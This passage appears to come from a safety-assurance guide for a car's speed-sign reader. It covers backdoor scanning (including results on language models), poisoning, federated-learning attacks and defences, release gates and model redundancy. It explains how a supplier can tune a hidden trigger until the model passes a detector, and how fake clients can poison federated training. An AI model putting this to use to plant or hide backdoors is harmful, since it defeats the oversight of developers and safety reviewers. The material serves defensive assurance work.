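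detection rate = Φ( √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.645 )

The last column below is calculated from this formula, not measured. The AUC is the best that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in each round.

| Models under test | AUC | Estimated detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 80% |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 0.93 | 67% |
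| Street-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 | 45% |
| Detectors of hostile network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 19% |

The perfect score came from a round in which the language models' triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When testers later tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the AUC fell in the worst case to roughly that of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker triggers lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. An unreliable trigger may be enough for an attacker who targets cars. If a trigger on a road sign works on one approach in five, about twenty of every hundred passing cars will misread the sign.

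Reese's team also found that detectors easily overfit to the models in one round and were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training. Adapting a detector from images to text took substantial work. Clean models with accidental triggers caused false alarms throughout the programme. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, so a car maker that buys scans should use more than one supplier.

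A scan can also produce a picture of the suspected trigger for a person to check. In a 2024 competition, one of the TrojAI testing teams reconstructed triggers from an image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. 85% correctly identified a fork, but only 3% identified an apple, which is worse than guessing. A reviewer should not treat an unrecognisable pattern as harmless.

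### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose, in invented numbers, that 1% of suppliers' models contain a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. If the sign reader passes:

P(backdoor | pass) = 0.01 × 0.10 / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1%

That is a tenfold improvement. If the detector raises an alarm, the probability of a backdoor rises only to about 15%, because clean models are so much more common that they produce most of the alarms. In TrojAI's street-sign collection, 144 of the 288 training models had a backdoor. With that mixture, the same alarm would be right 95% of the time, so a detector's contest results overstate how reliable its alarms are in ordinary use. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost no published defences report false alarms on clean models, and this calculation can't be done without that figure.

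The improvement also depends on the attacker's choice of backdoor. If the detector cannot see the chosen kind, a backdoored model passes as often as a clean one:

| Backdoor | Chance that a backdoored model passes | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| A kind that the detector catches 90% of the time | 10% | 0.1% |
| A kind that it catches 45% of the time, as estimated for street signs | 55% | 0.6% |
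| Half the attackers use the 90% kind and half an invisible one | 52.5% | 0.6% |
| Always an invisible kind | 95% | 1% |

A supplier who can download the detector can test the model against it before delivery and change the trigger until the model passes. The last row therefore applies to a capable supplier, and the first to a careless one or to someone who has unknowingly passed on another person's backdoor. The scan is worth running because it takes little effort, but the author should state which of these cases it addresses.

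The starting figure of 1% is a guess, since nobody knows how many models contain backdoors. If attackers put the trigger on 1 sign in 1,000 and it always works, a 1% chance of a backdoor adds an average of 1 in 100,000 to the error rate, which uses up the whole allowance for poisoning and backdoors. But every car carries the same model, so there is a 99% chance that the true addition is zero and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, ten times what G1 allows. An author who reports only the average hides the possibility that the whole fleet fails together.

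### Defences that tolerate a hidden backdoor

A robustness certificate holds regardless of who trained the model. No trigger on a single small sticker can change how the model reads the 1,200 test signs with patch certificates, even if a malicious supplier designed the network around that trigger. A backdoor could still work on the other 800 test signs, on signs outside the test set, or with a larger trigger.

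Adding random noise gives weaker protection against a planted backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input neutralises any trigger much smaller than the noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can plant a larger one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers for all inputs around a chosen one, so that the noisy copies agree on the wrong answer.

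Their own method is to ask the model only questions that the attacker could not have anticipated. Take a program P that adds two numbers modulo n but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, pick a random u and calculate

P( P(x, u), P(y, −u) )

Each call to P receives inputs that look random, even if an attacker chose x and y because P gets their sum wrong. If errors are independent, all three calls are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, without anyone needing to know whether P contains a backdoor or where it is.

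The 2024 paper extends this idea to tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. This assumption is about the correct answers, not the model, so a dishonest supplier can't violate it. Estimating braking distance from speed might qualify, because the distance is close to a polynomial in speed. Reading speed-limit signs does not, because nobody knows a formula for calculating the limit on one sign from a model's answers to random other images.

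Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender could instead recognise a trigger when it arrives. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
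4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input, or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can draw several random samples of inputs, record the received function's answers, learn a prediction rule from each sample, and reject a suspicious input if most of the rules disagree with the function's answer on it. This works when the backdoor affects so few inputs that the samples almost always miss it. The defender's best possible chance of winning is about 1 − c·V·ε, where c is a constant, ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible combination. If V were 10 million, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than 1 input in 10 million for the guarantee to be useful.

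Computing time is another obstacle. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under assumptions similar to those of Kalavasis and colleagues, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small programs. For the sign reader, the most important assumption in this theory is that the trigger is random, since the attacker would otherwise win too easily. A real attacker chooses the trigger, so the theory gives little direct support to a claim about stickers.

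Repairing a suspect model has had partial success. In TrojAI's tests on street-sign classifiers, one team trained a second network to correct the classifier's internal signals. The triggers still worked on 7% of the images that carried them, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 96% or above. Removing parts of the network left the triggers working on 24% and lowered the backdoored models' accuracy to 71%. The correcting network had learned from other backdoored classifiers with patch triggers, so it might work less well against a new kind of trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current repair method can guarantee that a backdoor is gone.

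### Rebuilding a trigger after an attack

The most favourable recent result for defenders concerns backdoors planted through mislabelled training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot use such examples to plant a trigger rule that nobody else could work out from examples, such as one based on a signature scheme. If the rule enters the model only through the labels, then training itself learns the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat that training and obtain the rule.

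Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers made of 16 numbers. In one version, the backdoor depended on whether the number in a single secret position was large. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's model distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copy of the rule reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers with a secret key, and both were about 50% accurate, which is no better than chance. The attacker's model had memorised many of its training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

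The result does not show how to detect a backdoor or how to obtain examples of the trigger. In one experiment, an existing trigger-inversion method supplied usable examples, but the method became unreliable when the trigger combined nine or ten separate strings. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the parameters, tamper with the random numbers or optimise the training inputs themselves, as some clean-label attacks do.

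For the sign reader, Kaneko's result belongs in the plan for responding to an attack. If police collect several hundred signs with suspicious stickers, the developers have reason to expect that they can train a filter for the whole family of triggers, not just those stickers. Before the first incident they have no such examples, so the result does not support a claim that the model is clean.

### Controlling and checking the training run

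An inspector cannot rule out a well-hidden backdoor, so the strongest evidence is often about how the developers made the model. Suppose access controls and independent checks reduce the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.2%. If the model then passes the 90% detector, the probability falls to about 0.02%. If an attacker would use a kind of backdoor that the detector cannot find, passing doesn't change the probability, and only the process evidence lowers it from 1% to 0.2%. The 1% and 0.2% figures are judgements.

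Verifiable training is the most ambitious form of this evidence. The contractor returns the model with a cryptographic proof that the agreed algorithm ran on the agreed data, and the car maker can check the proof with much less work than repeating the training. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that their white-box backdoor would pass this check, because the contractor followed the algorithm and tampered only with the random numbers. The proof therefore has to cover the random numbers too. The car maker could supply them, the contractor could prove that it drew them honestly, or several servers could generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

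Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The method suits a contractor who only provides computers. If the car maker hires the contractor for expertise, the contractor chooses the data, the architecture and the algorithm, and a proof that the computer followed those choices does not show that the contractor made them honestly. The same problem arises if the car maker builds on a network that a supplier has already trained, because that network replaces the random starting values and the supplier therefore chooses the starting point.

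A model as small as the sign reader allows a simpler check. For version 1, the car maker could proceed as follows:

1. The developers fix the images, labels, code and settings, and record a hash of each.
2. Someone outside the development team then picks the random seed, the number from which the software generates all its random choices.
3. The contractor trains the model and saves the parameters at regular intervals.
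4. The car maker repeats the training on its own computers, starting from the same seed.
5. The car maker installs its own copy and records its hash.

The order of the first two steps matters, because a contractor who knows the seed in advance can adjust the code or data to suit it. In step 5, the car maker installs its own copy, so it does not have to trust the contractor's parameters, although it still depends on the contractor's code. This also avoids having to compare the two copies, which may not match exactly because different computers round numbers differently. An attacker could hide a small change within the permitted difference.

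Repeating only part of the training gives much weaker evidence than repeating all of it. If the log divides the run into 1,000 segments and an auditor repeats 50 of them at random, the auditor has a 5% chance of catching a contractor who tampered with one segment. Tampering with one segment is enough to insert a backdoor, because the contractor can edit the parameters directly between two saved points. For a large language model, where a full repeat would cost too much, the author should report the 5% chance of detection, not just that an auditor checked the log.

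Insiders can defeat all of this. Reese and colleagues cite a Reuters report that a ByteDance intern allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. A log is poor evidence against someone who can edit it, so the author should show that no one acting alone can change the data, the code and the log, and that a second person reviewed the code before training. The access controls in EN 304 223 support part of this argument.

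With such records, the author can replace the sub-claim "No outside data or software has planted a backdoor in the reader" with one that a reviewer can check: "The car maker trained version 1 itself, from recorded data and reviewed code, with a seed that the developers did not choose and no parameters from outside." A missing hash or an unreviewed file would refute the new claim. It covers neither poisoned images, which need the separate argument about the training data, nor flaws that the code reviewers missed.

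## Federated and continually retrained models

The car maker can repeat the training of version 1, but customers' cars run version 12, and version 13 will replace it next week. Retraining changes the model's parameters, and therefore which 30 signs a sticker can make it classify as 70. Once version 13 is installed, the sticker report, patch certificates and backdoor scan for version 12 will describe a model that no car uses. Evidence about how the company works, such as code reviews and access controls, remains valid as long as people keep working that way. The assurance argument therefore has to cover the process that produces each version, and the team has to repeat some tests every week.

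### Attackers who wait for the next version

Vassilev and colleagues describe three documented poisoning attacks on working systems that learned continuously from public input. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it in less than a day because users had poisoned it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter so that their later malicious emails would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspected malware, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples to make the system misclassify a family of ransomware. These attackers made their poisoned examples after the first release and counted on later updates, so even perfect control of the original training data would not have stopped them.

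Tay changed while people were talking to it, which left no time for checks, whereas weekly retraining leaves a few days for them. However, the photographs of an altered sign come from honest customers' cars, and thousands of cars may pass it, so limiting the number of images per car is not enough. The company also needs to limit the number of images per sign, which it can do using each photograph's location.

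The source of the labels determines whether these photographs do harm. If the software labels each one with the sign reader's own output, a sticker that makes version 12 read a 30 as a 70 produces a photograph of a 30 labelled 70, and version 13 learns the mistake. If the label comes from a correct map or a careful person, training on the same photograph works like adversarial training.

### Training without collecting the images

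Suppose that the car maker decides to leave the photographs in the cars to protect customers' privacy, and switches to federated learning. Each training round has three steps:

1. The server picks some cars at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each car trains the model on its own photographs and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the parameters.
3. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

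new parameters = old parameters + Σᵢ wᵢ·uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the update from car i, and the weight wᵢ is usually that car's share of the images in the round. The server never receives an image, so the company can no longer check hashes, clean the data or limit the number of images per sign. Someone who has hacked a car can send any update.

One hacked car can control a plain average of the cars' updates. Suppose ten cars have equal weight and nine honest ones propose to raise a parameter by 1. An attacker who wants the average to be −5 sends −59, because (9 − 59) / 10 = −5. Attackers who don't know the other updates can't hit a target this exactly, but they can still ruin the model by sending a huge number. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no linear rule for combining updates can tolerate even one Byzantine participant, meaning one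 that may behave in any way.

### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a result that a few extreme updates cannot drag far away. Three of them are well known:

- The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately and uses the middle value of the proposed changes.
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also handles each parameter separately. If the server expects f malicious clients, as participants in federated learning are called, it drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest.
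- Krum, which Blanchard's team proposed, judges whole updates. For each of the n updates, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. It then uses the update with the lowest total and ignores the rest.

In an invented example, seven cars, two of them malicious, send changes to a single parameter. The five honest cars send changes of 5, 9, 10, 12 and 14, which average 10.

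| Rule | Both attackers send −100 | Both attackers send 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −21.4 | 8.9 |
| Median | 9 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean (f = 2) | 8 | 8.3 |
| Krum (f = 2) | 12 | 6 |

All three robust rules withstand the crude attack. Against the careful one, Krum does worse than the plain average and selects the attackers' value, 6. Krum picks the value with the smallest sum of squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. For an attacker's 6, those neighbours are the other attacker's 6 and the honest 5 and 9, so the score is 0 + 1 + 9 = 10. The best honest score is 17, for the value 12. The attackers score lower because they submit identical values, while the honest cars' values vary with the roads they have photographed.

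*Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) states that all three rules in theory tolerate any share of malicious clients below one half, and that the trimmed mean requires knowing how many there are. Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3, which allows 2 malicious clients out of 7, or 48 out of 100.

The guarantees also depend on how much the honest updates agree. A condition for Krum in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) requires, for n = 7 and f = 2, that the squared length of the average honest update be more than 54 times the variance of the honest updates. In the example, the squared average is 100 and the variance is 9.2, so the condition fails and the proof does not apply. For the trimmed mean, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves an error of roughly

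α/√k + 1/√(k·m)

where α is the share of malicious clients, k is the number of examples per client and m is the number of clients. Recruiting more clients shrinks only the second term. The damage from the malicious share shrinks only if each client has more data.

Developers often prefer Multi-Krum, which selects several updates by Krum's criterion and averages them. It had worked better than Krum in practice for years before *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it is robust.

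### Attacks that stay inside the rules

Researchers next developed fuller versions of the careful attack in the table. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), by Fang and others, reports attacks that substantially raised the error rates of four supposedly robust methods on four real-world datasets. The attackers estimate the average honest update, reverse its direction and look for a size that the server's rule will still accept. The paper also adapted two defences from ordinary data poisoning, one of which worked only in some cases. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published a stronger attack, which picks its direction to suit the dataset and searches for the largest shift the server's rule will accept.

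Later that year, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two colleagues at Google questioned how much such attacks matter. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) points out that studies of these attacks usually assume that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the clients. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for an attacker who only corrupts the data on devices, and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and writes the updates directly. They assume that the operator blocks fake accounts, and they study only untargeted attacks, which aim to lower overall accuracy.

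At these shares, the attacks cost Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and norm bounding 1 percentage point of accuracy or less. Norm bounding is the cheapest of these rules and simply shrinks any update that exceeds a set length. For the plain average, which has no defence, the paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | Corrupted data on 0.1% of clients | Malicious updates from 0.01% of clients |
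|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper calls the plain average highly robust on this evidence, but a drop in accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% increases errors by 60%. The figures also conflict with a later section, which gives FEMNIST losses of about 5 points for corrupted data and 2 for malicious updates, reversing which attack causes the larger loss. This discrepancy does not affect the result for the robust rules. All the figures use the model's highest accuracy in any round, which assumes that the operator can recognise and keep the best version.

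Much of the resistance comes from selecting clients at random. In the FEMNIST test, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients per round, so if three or four are compromised, at least one takes part in only about 0.5% of rounds, or two or three rounds out of 500.

Robust aggregation rules can reduce accuracy even without an attack. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, the trimmed mean and norm bounding matched the plain average at 86.6%, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Krum probably does so badly because it uses only one client's update and the clients hold different data.

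### Who can join

The debate has since centred on how an attacker gets clients. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, assume that attackers register fake clients, for example by simulating Android phones on a laptop. With 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, their attack left the model performing close to random guessing, or worse, in 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and method, where the methods were the plain average and eight defences.

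The attack by Xie's team needs no knowledge of the defence or of the honest updates. The team noticed that earlier attacks kept changing direction, so that one round cancelled the damage of another. Their fake clients pick a random direction at the start and push the model that way in every round, pushing less hard whenever the model stops moving in that direction. The team also built a detector for updates that always point the same way, but the attack evaded it by flipping a small part of the direction at random in each round.

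*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supports the sceptics. Its tests used 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious, with random selection and varied data, devices and connections. Several attacks that look strong in idealised tests became unstable or visibly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy. The paper is an unpolished preprint and tested no defences, so it does not show which are sufficient. It also lists nine industry federated learning platforms, seven of which offer no security guarantee against poisoning. Simple defences may be enough, but many operators would have to add them. *XFED* (2026) proposes an attack in which the malicious clients do not need to cooperate.

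A car maker can keep out simulated cars by storing a secret key in a protected chip in each vehicle. That brings the sign reader closer to Shejwalkar's conditions, but three differences remain. In a fleet of 50,000 cars, 0.01% is five cars, which an attacker could rent. If 2% of the fleet passes a sign with a sticker on it, 2% of the clients hold altered photographs without any hacking, which is 20 times the share the paper considers realistic, although each of those cars also has many normal photographs, which weakens the effect. Most importantly, the attacker wants the sign reader to read 30s as 70s and does not care about overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple relabelling can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although the same technique has no effect when it targets overall accuracy.

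Privacy protection can also interfere with defences. Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean compare individual updates, so the author must check that the chosen privacy method allows the chosen defence.

### Certificates for clients and for time

Certified federated methods apply the voting used in partition aggregation to clients. FLCert, as Xie and colleagues describe it, trains several global models on different groups of clients and takes a majority vote. If each client belongs to one group, a malicious client can corrupt only one model. To withstand 240 fake clients, the server would need at least 480 models that all agree. With 1,440 clients in total, each model would learn from three of them. The guaranteed accuracy therefore falls to zero at moderate numbers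 of malicious clients. In Shejwalkar's comparison on CIFAR-10, two certified methods reached 74.2% and 64.1% accuracy without an attack.

All these guarantees limit the number of malicious examples or clients. For continual retraining, Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit time instead and let the attacker insert or remove any number of examples. They define two measures:

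- Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack started.
- Duration is the time between the first poisoned example and the last.

One defence trains a separate model on each period's data and lets the most recent models vote. An attack that began eight weeks ago cannot have affected a model trained on data from nine weeks ago.

For the sign reader, suppose that each weekly model learns from one week of images and the latest 25 models vote. On one sign, 21 models read 30 and 4 read 70, and those four are all more than nine weeks old. If the attack started within the last 8 weeks, it could have affected at most the newest 8 models, all of which read 30. Even if all 8 switched to 70, the vote would still favor 30 by 13 to 12. With 9 suspect models, the vote could favor 70 by 13 to 12, so the guarantee no longer holds. The vote on this sign also withstands any earlier attack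 that lasted up to 8 weeks.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on news headlines from 2012 to 2017, with one model per month and 24 voting models. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the predicted category was provably safe against attacks that had started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The task was difficult, and a single model trained on the latest month classified only 54% of headlines correctly.

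The proof assumes that attackers cannot choose the date of an example, so the car maker should use the date on which its server received each image and ignore the car's clock. The monthly models in the experiment also shared a network that others had pretrained, and a backdoor in it would affect every vote. Old models cannot vote for a speed limit introduced after they were trained. The certificate does not cover an attacker who leaves stickers up for a year.

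### An argument about the update process

Temporal certificates cover one part of the argument about retraining. The whole could look like this, for weekly training on images that the company collects:

```
R1  GOAL: Every version in customers' cars meets the claims
    that the author made for version 12.
 |
 +-- R2  GOAL: Nobody can contribute enough images to change
 |       how the next version reads a sign.
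 |         Sn1  SOLUTION: Log of sources, with limits per car
 |              and per sign
 |
 +-- R3  GOAL: A version that reads signs worse than the
 |       baseline does not leave the company.
 |         Sn2  SOLUTION: Gate results on the trusted test set
 |
 +-- R4  GOAL: If a bad version gets out, the cars return to
 |       a safe one within a day.
 |         Sn3  SOLUTION: Report of a rollback drill
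 |
 +-- R5  GOAL: The team reopens this argument when its
         assumptions change.
           Sn4  SOLUTION: Log of changes and decisions
```

For R2, the company should also hold new images back for a few weeks before training on them, so that drivers and road authorities have time to report altered signs and the team can delete those photographs before any version is trained on them. ETSI's requirement to check the data again at every revision also applies to R2.

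R3 depends on a release gate, a set of tests that a new version must pass before the company sends it to cars. Customers must not be able to influence the test set. Employees can photograph the signs with the company's own cars, record the true limits on the spot and store the images where the training software cannot reach them. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that without a reliable benchmark, an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy under attack may never learn that it could have reached 85%.

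### Fifty-two small losses

A gate that compares each version only with the one before it can let a model deteriorate badly. Suppose that a new version passes if its accuracy is no more than 0.3% lower, in relative terms, than the previous one's. After 52 weekly releases, the remaining share of the original accuracy could be

0.997⁵² ≈ 0.855

That is a relative loss of 14.5%, even though every release passed. A reader that started at 97% accuracy would have fallen to 83%. An attacker can exploit this by adding a little poisoned data each week, and ordinary drift can do the same damage without an attacker.

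The gate therefore has to compare each version with a fixed baseline, such as the last fully reviewed version. The 0.3% allowance then covers the whole year. The team should also keep the weekly comparison. If the reader has improved from 97% to 98.5%, an attacker could push it back to 97% in one week without failing the baseline test, and only the comparison with the previous version would catch the drop.

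The test set also has to be large enough to keep false alarms rare. On 2,000 signs, a relative loss of 0.3% is about six signs. If two equally good versions each misread 20 signs that the other gets right, the new version would fail by chance about one week in five. With 20,000 signs and proportionally more disagreements, this would happen about once in 500 weeks. Frequent false alarms may tempt a team to retrain with new random seeds until a version passes, which weakens the gate. A bad version with a 20% chance of passing has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so the log should record every attempt.

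When the signs on the road change, the team can add photographs of the new signs to the test set, but it has to run the baseline version on them too. If the team uses the current version to set the expected score for the new signs, the baseline starts to drift again.

The gate should also count overstated limits separately for each group of signs, because an average hides an attack on a few of them. Its tests should include signs with stickers. Each week the team can automatically repeat the patch certificates and refit known sticker attacks, but it has no time for the six-week outside test. Either the company must release new versions less often, or the author must add an assumption that retraining with the same method does not make the reader much easier to attack. The weekly automatic attacks partly support that assumption, but they would miss a weakness that only a new kind of attack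 could find.

### Rollback and reopening the argument

A rollback has to return to a version trained before the poisoning began, which may not be the previous one. If poisoned images first entered the training data for version 5 and the team discovers this at version 12, the cars need version 4. The company must therefore keep old versions, their hashes and the dates of their training images. It also has to remove the poisoned images, or the next retraining will reintroduce the fault. Vassilev et al. describe poison forensics, a technique that traces a detected misreading back to the training examples responsible.

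With federated learning, the company has no images to delete. Vassilev and colleagues report that most federated backdoors fade if the compromised clients do not take part regularly, but that attackers can make a backdoor last longer by placing it in rarely used parameters, so waiting for it to fade is not a safe substitute for a rollback.

A routine version that passes the gate only needs its own records. Other events should make the author reopen part of the tree:

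| Event | Part to reopen |
|---|---|
| A new source of images or a new way of labelling them | R2 and the argument about poisoned data |
| New training code, architecture or aggregation rule | The sticker evidence for G3, the backdoor argument and the baseline |
| A new speed limit or sign design | The test set and G2 |
| A version fails the gate for no known reason | R2, with all releases on hold |
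| Someone publishes a stronger sticker attack | G3 for the version in the cars |

In the last case, a rollback may not help because the older versions could be just as easy to fool. Until the team has tested them against the new attack, the cruise control should not raise its speed based on the reader alone.

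## Redundant models and the limits of diversity

If a new sticker attack defeats every stored version of the sign reader, the car needs a second component that still works. The usual argument for adding one is that if two components each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and fail independently, both fail on 1 in a million. N-version programming applies this reasoning to software. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer compares the programs' outputs. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 used two such programs, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed.

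### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed.

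If the versions failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 tests. The actual number was 1,255, and eight versions failed together on two of those tests. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Shared teaching does not explain the overlap, since the common faults involved programs from both universities.

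Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggests that their program may be close to a worst case, because its logic hides many internal errors except on certain inputs, and those inputs are the same for every version. However, he also found shared faults in other experiments, caused mainly by the specification. In an experiment on reactor shutdown software, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. The training data act as much of the specification for a learned component. Two sign readers trained on the same mislabelled photographs can learn the same mistakes, whether the labels are wrong by accident or through poisoning.

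Redundancy still helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that majority votes among three of the 27 versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some sets of three were considerably worse than some single versions, so the average is weak evidence about any particular set.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even perfectly separate development does not produce independent failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x, which measures how difficult that input is. For any one input, two separate teams fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs:

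P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

If two models failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared average. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 98% of signs are clean and every model reads them correctly, while the other 2% are faded and any separately trained model has a 50% chance of misreading each one. Each model has an error rate of 1%, so if their errors were independent, two models would fail together on 1 sign in 10,000. Instead they fail together on 2% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of signs, which is 50 times as many. When one model makes a mistake, the sign must be faded, so the chance that the other is also wrong rises from 1% to 50%.

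Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, A and B, and therefore find different inputs difficult:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than it would if A and B failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues consider this possible in theory but see no way to justify assuming it in practice. They also warn that a second method that is very different but much less reliable can make the pair worse.

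So the author cannot multiply two error rates of 1 in 1,000 and claim 1 in a million. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the team would need to test about three million signs without a joint failure. Aircraft software needs far lower failure rates, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at those rates.

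### How an attack carries over

All these models assume that inputs arrive by chance. An attacker looks for inputs on which both components fail, and does not need access to either of them. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect data similar to the target's training data.
2. Train a substitute model on it.
3. Use the substitute's gradients to find an adversarial example.
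4. Try that example on the target.

They explain the success of step 4 by approximating the target's loss as a straight-line function of the change. Let the attacker make a change of length ε in the direction of the substitute's gradient. Then:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · (length of the target's gradient) · cos(angle between the two gradients)

An attacker who knows the target can reduce the angle between the substitute's gradient and the target's to zero. If the gradients are 60° apart, the transferred attack raises the loss half as much as it would if they were aligned, and doubling ε offsets the reduction. A defender can therefore reduce transfer either by making the target less sensitive to its input or by making its gradients point in a different direction from those of likely substitutes.

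A third factor is how irregular the substitute's loss is. An attack on a complex model can get stuck at a point that fools only that model, so simpler models usually make better substitutes. Demontis and colleagues confirmed the analysis on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. They also recommend attacks that make the substitute as confident as possible in the wrong answer, since these transfer better than attacks that stop at the smallest successful change. A team that tests its backup reader only with smallest-change attacks will probably underestimate how well attacks transfer to it.

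### Measured transfer rates

The measured rate depends heavily on the attack. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) built attacks on 1,000 images, changing each colour value by at most 16/255. They built the attacks using ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. They then tested them on other networks, including a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and compares them with one another.

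| Attack built on ResNet-50 | Fools ResNet-50 | Fools VGG-16 (convolutional) | Fools a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated small gradient steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| The same with momentum, which smooths the direction of the steps | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Adjusting the substitute's parameters during the attack | 98.6% | 91.5% | 60.0% |
| Retraining the substitute so that its gradients follow the data more closely | 94.3% | 96.8% | 75.3% |

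A developer who ran only the attack in the top row could report that a transformer backup resists 92.5% of transferred attacks, but the attack in the bottom row fools the same transformer ten times as often.

Forcing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any wrong label. In a comparison of nine attacks that alter the image before calculating gradients, the best attack made the transformer give the chosen label on 41.5% of images. The sign reader's attacker falls between these two cases, because any label with a higher limit would serve their purpose.

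Models with similar architectures share more weaknesses. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that attacks transferred between vision transformers 91.1% to 93.4% of the time, and between convolutional networks 72% to 82.4% of the time. But *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports that its own attack, built on one transformer, fooled convolutional and transformer targets 93.58% of the time on average. A difference in architecture is therefore weak evidence of diversity by itself. All these figures are for small pixel changes, and the stickers tried on commercial cars transferred much less often.

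### Two sign readers

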